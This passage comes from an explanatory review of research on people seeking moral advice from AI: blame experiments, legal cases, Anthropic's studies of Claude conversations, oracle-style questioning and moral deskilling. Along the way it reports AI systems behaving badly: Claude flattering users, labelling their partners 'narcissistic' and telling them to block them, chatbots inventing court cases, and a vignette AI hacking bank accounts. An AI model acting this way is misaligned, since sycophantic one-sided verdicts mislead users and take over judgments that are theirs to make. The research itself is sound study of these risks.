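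The studies have other limits. They used hypothetical scenarios, all set in a bank, and were not preregistered, meaning that the researchers hadn't publicly committed to their analysis beforehand. The AI was also a teammate that shared the work, not just an adviser. Most importantly, the human never worked alone in any version, so the studies can't show whether an AI teammate leaves a person with more responsibility than having no teammate.

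The punishment experiment did have that baseline, and its results are consistent with those from the bank scenario. People who followed selfish advice were punished somewhat less than people who had acted alone. An AI took the same share of the blame as a human partner or adviser, or a smaller one. The gap between human and AI was much larger in the bank scenario (9 to 13 points when the human was another employee) than in the punishment experiment (2 points). This is probably because everyone in the punishment experiment knew who had made the choice, while participants in the bank scenario had to guess who had made the mistake, so their general ideas about machines had more influence.

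Everyone in the office also knows who reported the colleague. If the employee says an AI recommended it, people may be slightly more forgiving than if the employee had acted on a whim, but saying a friend recommended it would probably help at least as much.

### When people blame the machine

People blame AI systems heavily in some experiments, usually when the system chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking into bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 73.7 and the user's at 49.7. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the ratings were 47.4 for the AI and 86.7 for the user.

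Both versions describe delegation. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, which is closer to advice. Participants saw the human as the main cause, even when the AI had specified the hacking. People therefore put most of the blame on a person who orders an AI to commit a crime, and they seem to do the same with a person who commits one on an AI's instructions. When the story also mentioned the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one.

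*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) also found that people blame both the developer of an AI system and the company or hospital that uses it. The study's 1,153 participants read about an AI that rejects a job applicant or sends a patient with signs of a heart attack to the back of the queue. When the AI's explanation was that the applicant or patient was a woman, participants blamed the developer and the organization more, but hardly changed how much they blamed the AI.

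How much participants blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought machines were suitable targets for blame. Those who thought so blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans, and the rest did not blame it. The same disagreement may explain why answers about AI teammates at the bank varied so much.

In these stories the AI made the decision. The evidence on blame for AI advisers is mixed:

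- In Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, 200 participants read about judges who had followed advice on whether to grant bail, either from a program or from another judge. They blamed the two kinds of adviser about equally, but assigned the human adviser more of the duties that come with the job, such as protecting the defendant's rights.
- *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports that people blamed robot advisers more than human ones for the same recommendation. The average for advisers who recommended doing nothing was 5.3 for robots and 3.4 for humans.

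People can blame the adviser more without blaming the person who followed the advice any less. Separate ratings let them do this, but when they use a slider to divide 100 points between the two, any points they add to one must come from the other. Someone could hold a judge fully responsible for a bad bail decision and still think that the developers of the program that advised the judge should be ashamed.

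A study of car accidents may be a better guide to what happens when both parties make mistakes. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described fatal pedestrian accidents in cars controlled by a main driver and a backup driver, either or both of which could be a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, the main driver by failing to swerve and the backup by failing to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

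A human backup seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine. When a machine was the main driver and both drivers failed, its average rating for blame and causing the death was 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, even though it had behaved the same way in both cases. The difference between humans and machines disappeared in a version where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

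Following bad moral advice is similar, because the assistant recommends the wrong thing and the user fails to notice. If people judge such cases as they judged the car cases, they will blame the user more than the assistant. They may judge the employee even more harshly than the backup driver, who had seconds to react, because the employee could have thought about the advice overnight.

### Moral crumple zones

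People sometimes unfairly blame a human operator for a failure the operator had limited control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who takes the blame can end up protecting the technology instead.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters and had workers cut corners when testing valves. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential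 commission later criticized the whole organization, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

The operators did make mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that attention went only to the people nearest the controls and not to those who had designed the control room and run the plant. She chose these case studies to illustrate an idea, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

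The employee in the expense case isn't in a moral crumple zone, because they could have checked the receipts or talked to the colleague first. By contrast, a loan officer who has to approve 200 AI recommendations a day can formally object to any of them but has no time to examine them, and still has to sign the form.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign the blame they would like to put on an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. The jurors divided the legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot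 bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

Three jurors had started with the same answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, with 15% of the fault on the AI. They redistributed it very differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
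| Juror C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If the loss were $100,000, the victim would get $90,000 from juror A and $75,000 from juror C. Taking the AI off the form would cost juror C's victim $15,000, even though the facts of the case were the same.

How often blame shifts to the wrong people depends on where it should have gone. If the company should absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee, some of that share went to the wrong people in 71 of 97 answers, and in 48 of those the user took some of it. If each party's share should just grow in proportion, as juror B's did, users or victims ended up with more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 answers that blamed the AI. The lower figure is the safer estimate because the higher one depends on a view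 about what companies owe. Some of these changes may also be ordinary inconsistency, because the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status.

### Doctors who follow or overrule AI

Legal scholars used to worry that doctors would avoid medical AI because following an unusual recommendation could expose them to malpractice suits. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts they appoint rather than on juries. The researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2024.

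Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | American public | German public | German physicians |
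|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among the American public, the AI's support raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. It clearly raised ratings among the German public only for the standard dose, and among German physicians only for the nonstandard dose, where a doctor would most need the protection. The German public's ratings for the nonstandard dose and the physicians' ratings for the standard dose differed in the same direction, but those differences could be due to chance. All three groups gave the worst ratings to the doctor who gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice.

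This resembles the punishment experiment, in which people who followed advice fared better than people who ignored it. But every doctor in the story had consulted the AI, so the doctor study can't show whether having the system protects doctors or just makes it riskier to disagree with it. None of the doctors consulted a colleague, whose support might have protected them as much or more.

If doctors learn that overruling the AI looks bad when a patient is harmed, some may follow it against their better judgment. A manager whose company has licensed an AI system for ethics questions could do the same. But the differences in the experiment were modest, and even the least popular decision scored above the middle of the scale. People may also defer to a hospital's dosing software much more readily than to a chatbot's opinion about loyalty to a colleague.

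### Lawyers, an airline and the law

Courts have shown little sympathy for lawyers who trusted AI tools. Leib and colleagues describe an attorney who relied on them for legal documents that he submitted in October 2024. A judge recommended a $15,000 fine because the documents contained false information. Other lawyers have received fines of $1,000 or more, some for citing court cases that an AI had invented. Not knowing that the cases were invented didn't excuse these lawyers, because they had a duty to check what they filed and could easily have looked the cases up.

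Leib and colleagues also mention Air Canada, which was held responsible for its chatbot's bad advice. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had traveled. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

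The decisions are consistent even though the lawyers had to pay for relying on an AI and the airline's customer received compensation for doing so. In each case, responsibility fell on whoever should have made sure the information was right. The decisions are less helpful for moral advice because all the errors were about facts. If the employee's report turned out to be false, a court would presumably care about what the employee knew of the taxi rides, and very little about whether an assistant had called padded expenses theft.

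The law also distinguishes between human and AI advisers in a way that most of the experiments don't. A friend who talks someone into making a false accusation can be sued along with them, and people often face less criminal liability if another person coerced them. An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so if it contributed to the harm, a court can only divide the damages among the people and companies involved.

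Recent legislation mostly concerns the companies' share of the liability. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 Colorado law that covers certain discrimination cases in which an automated system materially influenced the decision. The law divides fault among the system's developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. In the European Union, strict liability will apply to AI products released from December 9, 2026, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Neither change settles whether someone who wrongs another person on an assistant's recommendation should get a lighter penalty.

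## Records of real conversations and surveys of users

Researchers use surveys and records of real conversations to find out how often people ask AI for moral advice and how they word the question. Courts see only the few cases in which relying on an AI went badly enough for someone to complain.

### How many people ask

Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) reports that 18% of 2,189 British adults had at some point used AI for advice about personal problems, and 7% for advice about romance. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* describes a later poll that the research firm Opinium conducted for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, which published it in October 2026. In that poll of 2,000 British adults, 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, as did 42% of Generation Z adults. The two polls asked different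 questions, so the difference between 18% and 21% doesn't show growth. In the United States, about one in ten adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center figures in Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026).

None of these figures is specifically about moral advice. "Personal guidance" could include moral questions, such as whether to break a promise, as well as non-moral ones, such as what to wear on a date.

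*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. Software identified about 38,000 (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Ethics was one of five smaller topics that made up the rest.

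Each conversation counted only under its most prominent topic, so moral questions aren't necessarily rare. A question about a colleague's padded expenses would probably have counted as career advice, and one about whether to apologize to a sister as relationship advice.

### When the assistant becomes the judge

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, examines 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were handing over their judgment. In its framework, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A conversation has "value judgment distortion potential" when the user delegates moral judgments, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI. The AI's values could then override the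 user's.

To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Rating | What happens in the conversation | How common |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives | All other conversations |
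| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment, for example by saying they trust only the AI's ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |

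Moderate and severe cases together make up about 1 in 190 conversations with Claude. That share is small, but about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moral questions seldom come up. If all these cases were requests for personal guidance, they would make up roughly 1 in 11 such requests. This upper estimate is rough because it combines two studies from different months.

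The researchers found moderate or severe potential for at least one of distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on healthcare or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software.

The scale is not ideal for finding moral outsourcing. Words such as "regularly" and "systematically" describe habits, but the model rated one conversation at a time. Someone who asks every evening, in a new conversation, who was right in that day's argument might never be rated above "mild", while someone who goes over a single quarrel for 80 messages might be rated "severe". The ratings are also approximate. The model came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but a "mild" rating meets that standard whether the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate".

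Software also grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, using illustrative phrases instead of real quotations. In one severe group, users asked about their romantic relationships over 15 to more than 200 exchanges, asking questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me". Claude called their partners "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and gave instructions such as "block them". In another group, Claude judged relatives, neighbors, business opponents and public figures, and sometimes divided the blame by percentage, as the mock jurors did. Users then cited its descriptions to justify increasingly aggressive behavior. Nearly all the users in the moderate and severe groups had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it.

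Claude had heard only one side of these quarrels. Anthropic's software found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations from 2026, but in 25% of those about relationships. The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't, and they pushed back most often about relationships. In the earlier sycophancy study, models sided with Reddit posters at a rate well above 25%, but the forum had judged all of those posters to be in the wrong, so the models had more opportunities to disagree.

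### Why potential is not the same as harm

Sharma and his co-authors compare the potential for distortion to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and largely determines how the patient understands the illness. This creates a risk even with an excellent doctor, but whether the patient is harmed depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, an employee who simply adopts an assistant's verdict on padded expenses may end up with the view they would have reached anyway. Readers of a transcript can rarely tell whether this happened, because it seldom includes enough about the person's deeper values.

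The researchers therefore looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as expressions of regret. They found such signs for actions in 0.018% of conversations and for beliefs in 0.048%, but none for value judgments. Finding none is weak evidence that no one's values were distorted, because people who regret a judgment may never go back to the conversation to say so. People whose values have shifted may also see nothing to regret, because they now judge by the new ones.

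In these records, the closest evidence of how responsible people felt comes from actions they regretted. In about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, usually to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. Some said things like "you made me do stupid things", which puts the responsibility on the adviser. Others said they should have listened to their own intuition, which sounds more like blaming themselves. The researchers didn't count how many said each. Many of these users had also let Claude write the words, so their cases fall between advice and delegation.

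Displacement of responsibility requires the user to treat the AI as an authority, and this seems to be rare in its extreme form. Anthropic estimates that severe cases, in which users might call Claude "Master" or ask its permission for everyday decisions, occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Milder cases, such as treating it as a mentor, occurred in about 1 in 175. The software that identified these cases also mistakenly flagged conversations in which users had Claude call them "Master". Still, conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority were more likely to have moderate or severe potential for distortion, and more often showed signs that the distortion had occurred.

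The logs mostly don't show what people did after the conversation. Anthropic cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that people are very likely to follow AI guidance, even when the stakes are high. So it is plausible that many users acted on Claude's verdicts, but the finding doesn't show whether they felt less responsible when they did.

### The rise during 2025

To study trends, *Who's in Charge?* used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It used this sample because Anthropic keeps these conversations for longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. This trend, too, covers potential distortion of beliefs, values and actions combined.

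The rise occurred partly because people increasingly rated conversations about relationships and other high-risk topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued gradually over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The rise may also come from changes in who gives feedback and why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate 1,000 conversations, including 500 that went wrong for technical reasons and 20 in which Claude acted as a moral judge. If a better model prevents half of the technical failures, and those users no longer bother to leave a rating, 750 rated conversations remain. The same 20 cases rise from 2% to 2.7% of the total, although nobody has changed how they ask for moral advice. The researchers couldn't rule out this kind of effect,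 so the trend is a reason to keep measuring but doesn't establish that users became more dependent.

### Why people like these answers

In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions. Most people who ask for a firm verdict seem to like getting one.

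Users gave lower ratings than average when the conversation contained signs that their value judgments or actions had actually become distorted. This comparison is partly circular, so it doesn't clearly show that people come to dislike the advice after acting on it. Expressions of regret were among the signs, and people who have just told Claude that they regret listening to it are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, which they usually didn't notice.

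People who click the buttons may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less decisive answer. An experiment in *LLMs as Oracles*, a study discussed below, provides a little evidence on this. It asked 200 people to choose between direct replies and versions from models trained to leave more of the judgment to the user. They preferred the direct replies overall, but chose the others when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

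Training models on such ratings may teach them to hand out verdicts. Sharma and his co-authors tested this risk with an Anthropic scoring model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment or decision, and generated 32 replies to each. 
Selecting the replies it scored highest hardly changed how often Claude took over. The scoring model therefore didn't favor such replies as much as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it didn't penalize them either.

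### Eight ways to ask

When an AI makes a judgment for a user, the user's question has usually invited it to. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on sycophantic advice, has since studied these questions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) defines oracle use as turning to an AI as an authority on subjective personal questions. The paper distinguishes four tasks and two ways of asking for help with each. Users can ask the AI to act as an oracle and supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or wording, or to take an alternative role and supply material they can work with. The examples below apply the eight roles to the expense case.

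| Task | Oracle role | Example | Alternative role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | Why is my colleague doing this? | Contextualizer | What are some common reasons for padding expenses? |
| Judging what is right or appropriate | Evaluator | Would it be disloyal to report it? | Deliberator | How might different people see reporting a colleague? |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | Should I report it? | Strategist | What are my options, and where might each lead? |
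| Writing | Ghost-writer | Write the report to personnel for me. | Editor | Here is my report. Make it shorter. |

Researchers used a language model to assign roles to messages from two public collections of conversations. The first, WildChat, contains conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024. The researchers used 60,376 of its messages, all with something personal or subjective in them. The second, ThoughtTrace, contains 8,526 messages from 1,058 people in 2026. Most messages from both collections fitted none of the roles, often because they were about facts, code or fiction.

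When users did ask for help judging what was right or appropriate, they asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time in both collections. When they were choosing what to do, 44% of messages in one collection and 45% in the other asked the AI to decide, while the rest asked for options or likely consequences.

The striking figure for judgments partly reflects how people ordinarily raise moral questions. They ask "Was I wrong?", whether of a friend or a machine, and hardly anyone starts by asking which factors might matter. A person can also ask for a verdict and then argue with it, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their roles capture how people ask, not what they do with the answer. The evaluator role also includes some non-moral questions, such as how something will turn out.

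The labels are reasonably reliable. Two human experts and the model each assigned one of the eight roles or "none" to a sample of messages, and any two of them agreed more than 70% of the time, far more often than they would by chance. Reasonable people would still disagree about how to label many of the messages.

### What changed over four years

People who share their conversations publicly may not be typical, so Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that let people analyze their own chat histories and donate the results without revealing the text. Fifty-two Americans donated labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

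The share of oracle messages rose fairly steadily over the period. Its correlation with time was 0.80, where 1 would mean a perfectly straight rise and 0 no trend. This figure doesn't measure how large the rise was. Requests for interpretations and decisions became more common, while requests for options became less common.

The evidence that people increasingly ask AI for moral verdicts is weaker. Cheng and colleagues don't report a clear rise in the evaluator role among the donors. In WildChat, that role rose as a share of personal questions, but not significantly as a share of all messages. On this evidence, people are increasingly asking AI what to do and what other people mean, and perhaps also who is in the right.

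The donors were also a select group. Of the 932 people who started the initial survey, 139 met the conditions, which included regular use of Claude or ChatGPT for personal matters, and 52 of those finished the study. Even among them, the trend could reflect improvements in the models as much as changes in the users. Someone who wouldn't have trusted a 2022 chatbot to interpret a tense text from their mother might reasonably trust a 2026 one.

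#### What people think they ask

Before seeing their results, the donors ranked the eight roles by how often they remembered using AI in each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role, a little better than the six or seven expected from random guessing.

The donors' mistakes were mostly in one direction. As a group, they ranked the deliberator, which lays out considerations without choosing between them, as their second most common use, but it came second to last in their records. They ranked the decision-maker fourth, but it came first. This is a reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how they use AI. Participants in the first trolley experiment similarly underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them.

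After seeing their results, 51 of the 52 accepted them as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" The same person attributed this to feeling overwhelmed by decisions and wanting something else to make them. Another asked AI to decide things mainly when stressed, and went back to deciding alone when life calmed down. These comments fit the idea that people take advice to escape an unpleasant choice. The trolley experiments couldn't test that idea.

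Nineteen donors said they meant to rely less on AI in this way, but nobody checked whether they did. The tool had described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few people would like to find that they mostly do the first, so the labels may have caused some of the dismay. They may also have encouraged donors to give flattering answers about themselves beforehand. Twenty-five donors said they used AI about as much as they wanted to, and 23 said they used it too much, so the dismay was far from universal.

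### What makes people ask for verdicts

People may ask an AI for verdicts more often than they would ask a human. To test this, Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans talk with one of three AI models about a personal decision they were unsure about, such as one about work or a relationship. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while for the others the model posed as a human and they believed it was another participant.

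Oracle messages, which ask to be told what to do, made up 20.0% of what people sent to the AI and 11.1% of what they sent to the supposed human. Most of the gap came from requests to make the decision. Still, oracle messages were common in both groups, with 65% of those who knew it was an AI and 51% of those who thought it was a human sending at least one.

The models may have talked differently when playing a human, so part of the gap could come from their replies and not from what participants believed about them. The supposed human was also a stranger, and many people would hesitate to ask a stranger to decide whether they should leave their husband but might well ask their oldest friend. The experiment therefore shows only that people treat an AI more like an oracle than they treat a stranger online.

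Before the conversation, participants in the AI group had also described AI with a metaphor, and those with warmer metaphors were more likely to send an oracle message. Each standard deviation of warmth was associated with 55% higher odds, which would raise a 65% chance of sending at least one to about 75%. Warm feelings may lead people to ask for verdicts, or people who often get verdicts they like may come to feel warmly about AI.

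A chatbot's behavior also seems to affect what people ask it. Cheng and colleagues analyzed 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week study, in which researchers randomly assigned 1,015 Americans to talk regularly to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle messages made up 5.4% of the total with the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the balanced one. The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but the random assignment makes it good evidence of an effect.

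The challenging chatbot did not put people off asking for verdicts, which suggests that they weren't asking only because they enjoy agreement. It seems more likely that when a chatbot takes sides, people are prompted to ask which side it is on. Over the weeks, people increasingly asked the sycophantic chatbot to interpret them and other people, and the challenging one to judge right and wrong. Some of those asking for judgments may have been defending themselves, since someone who has just been contradicted is likely to reply, "So you think I was wrong?"

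Oracle use as a whole rose significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot. It also rose with the balanced one, but not significantly, and the difference between the two trends may be due to chance. The difference in the chatbots' overall rates is a firmer result. It suggests that developers can influence how often users ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues have also tried to train models to give fewer verdicts.

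### Whom else people ask

A person who asks an AI for moral advice might otherwise have asked a friend, worked the problem out alone or not thought about it at all. The effect on their responsibility and moral skill depends on which of these they would have done, because someone who would have copied a friend's verdict loses little practice by copying an AI's.

Conversation logs can't show whether AI is replacing other sources of advice. In Anthropic's guidance conversations, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or websites. The true share is probably higher, since people have little reason to tell a chatbot whom else they have asked. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so their alternative may have been no advice.

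In the Social Market Foundation's poll, 54% of those who use AI for personal advice said it was more helpful than their family and friends, and 30% said it was equally helpful, Christian Daily International reports. People who rate AI this highly might well stop asking anyone else, or they could keep asking family and friends too. Florence Enock of the Oxford Internet Institute, who led another survey of British users, says researchers still need to find out when AI support adds to human relationships and when it risks replacing them.

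*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 Americans in total. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

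Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they ask for more moral advice in general. Zheng and colleagues also asked how often people consulted 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. In their statistical model, this habit accounted for about 72% of the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot in the first survey, and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted authorities on morality accounted for a little over 20% in each. A general respect for authority, measured only in the second survey, made no separate contribution. This counts against the idea that believers are simply replacing one authority with another.

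These are correlations from surveys taken at a single moment, so the model can't establish what caused what. People answered the questions about prayer, human advice and chatbots on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", so those who tend to pick high numbers would make all three look connected. The answers about chatbots may also not be very accurate, since the donors in Cheng and colleagues' study remembered their own use poorly.

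If the results are right, the people who consult chatbots most about moral questions are mostly people who also consult other people a lot, not people with nobody to ask. But AI could still be replacing some of those human conversations. Someone who used to ask friends for moral advice five times a month, and now asks friends three times and a chatbot twice, would still appear in these surveys as someone who consults both people and chatbots.

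## Whether moral skill declines with use

Someone who asks an assistant for a verdict every week gets less practice at reaching verdicts alone. The fourth question about the expense case was whether the employee would judge the next case less well without help. Philosophers have good reasons to worry about this, but the most closely related evidence comes from studies of logic puzzles and bowel examinations, not moral judgment.

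### Vallor's argument

The best-known argument about moral deskilling began with soldiers. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, considers what happens to their character as machines take over decisions about the use of force. In outline:

1. Virtues such as honesty and courage are habits of character, and people acquire them only through repeated practice.
2. Practice also builds practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and respond to it.
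3. Machines that make moral decisions take away occasions for practice.
4. So people who rely on these machines lose their moral skills or never develop them.

Vallor uses honesty as an example. A beginner learns to tell the truth with guidance from an honest person. With practice, they also learn whom to tell, how much, when and how. The employee needs the same skill, because mentioning the taxi rides to the colleague in private, to a manager or to personnel would have very different results.

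Vallor doesn't think keeping a human in charge solves the problem. Someone who can veto a machine's decisions has to be able to tell good ones from bad, and people learn this by making such decisions themselves and getting feedback on their mistakes. Similarly, the employee can reject bad advice only if they recognize it as bad, so if their judgment weakens, taking advice could gradually turn into outsourcing.

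Vallor also thinks the loss would matter even if machines made better decisions than people. Many of us would be sorry if nobody could make beautiful things by hand any more, even if factories could supply them all, and she thinks moral skills are worth far more than handicraft. No experiment can settle whether the loss would matter, but Vallor says that whether people lose the skills is an empirical question that depends on how they use the technology. She mentions that in the 1920s people feared the telephone would unravel our capacity for moral interaction.

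### What an adviser takes over

Vallor was writing mostly about delegation, and an adviser usually takes over less than a delegate does. Handling a case like the padded expenses well takes at least four abilities: noticing that there is a moral issue, weighing the considerations, acting on the conclusion, and repairing any harm afterwards. The employee noticed the problem before asking and filed the report personally, so the assistant did only the weighing. If the report had turned out to be mistaken and the employee had asked the assistant to write the apology, they would also have missed some practice at repairing harm.

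Noticing a moral issue is probably the hardest part of moral skill to hand over to AI, since people can't ask about an issue they haven't seen. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose sniper team was hiding near the Afghan border in 2004. A girl of about five or six came up the trail with some goats to spot the team's position for Taliban fighters. She counted as a combatant under the laws of war, so the soldiers could have shot her legally, but none of them suggested it. They showed moral skill by seeing her as a child, without needing to deliberate.

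Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that no rulebook can capture this kind of perception. If they are right, an assistant could weaken it indirectly, because a user who gets used to lists of considerations that look complete may stop checking for what they leave out.

Learners seem to have more to lose than experienced adults. As Hovd summarizes Vallor's later work, people develop moral skills only if they have good models, some basic motivation, and enough mental and emotional resources and opportunities to practice. A manager who has dealt with thirty awkward cases has had that practice, but a 22-year-old who takes every awkward case in a first job to an AI assistant may not get it, and has little experience to check the assistant's answers against. HR Dive reports a similar warning from university researchers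 that managers may develop less moral insight as they outsource tasks to AI, especially if they are short of time and use it as a shortcut.

### Three kinds of decline

Claims about deskilling often run together three things that need different evidence:

- **Reliance at the time.** The employee follows the assistant's verdict even when it is wrong.
- **Worse performance without the AI.** The assistant is down one morning, and the employee handles a case worse than they would have before they started using it.
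- **Lasting loss.** The employee gives up the assistant, has plenty of time to practice, and still judges worse than before.

Relying on a tool can appear to weaken a skill in three ways. A person may still have the skill but not use it, like a driver who can read a map but follows a navigation app down the wrong street. The skill may also weaken but return with practice, like that of a driver who gets lost on the first day without the app and is fine by the end of the week. Only the third kind of decline, in which practice does not restore the skill, would justify saying that it has gone for good, and this kind is the hardest to measure.

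News coverage can blur this distinction. Scientific American reported that early results on AI and professional skills were "not good". It also cited a survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The worry is widespread, but the results are more mixed than the headline suggests.

### Accepting wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured people's reliance on AI while they were using it. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. One could see moral outsourcing as the equivalent for moral questions.

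The three experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles.

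| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to it also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their average confidence rating was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone.

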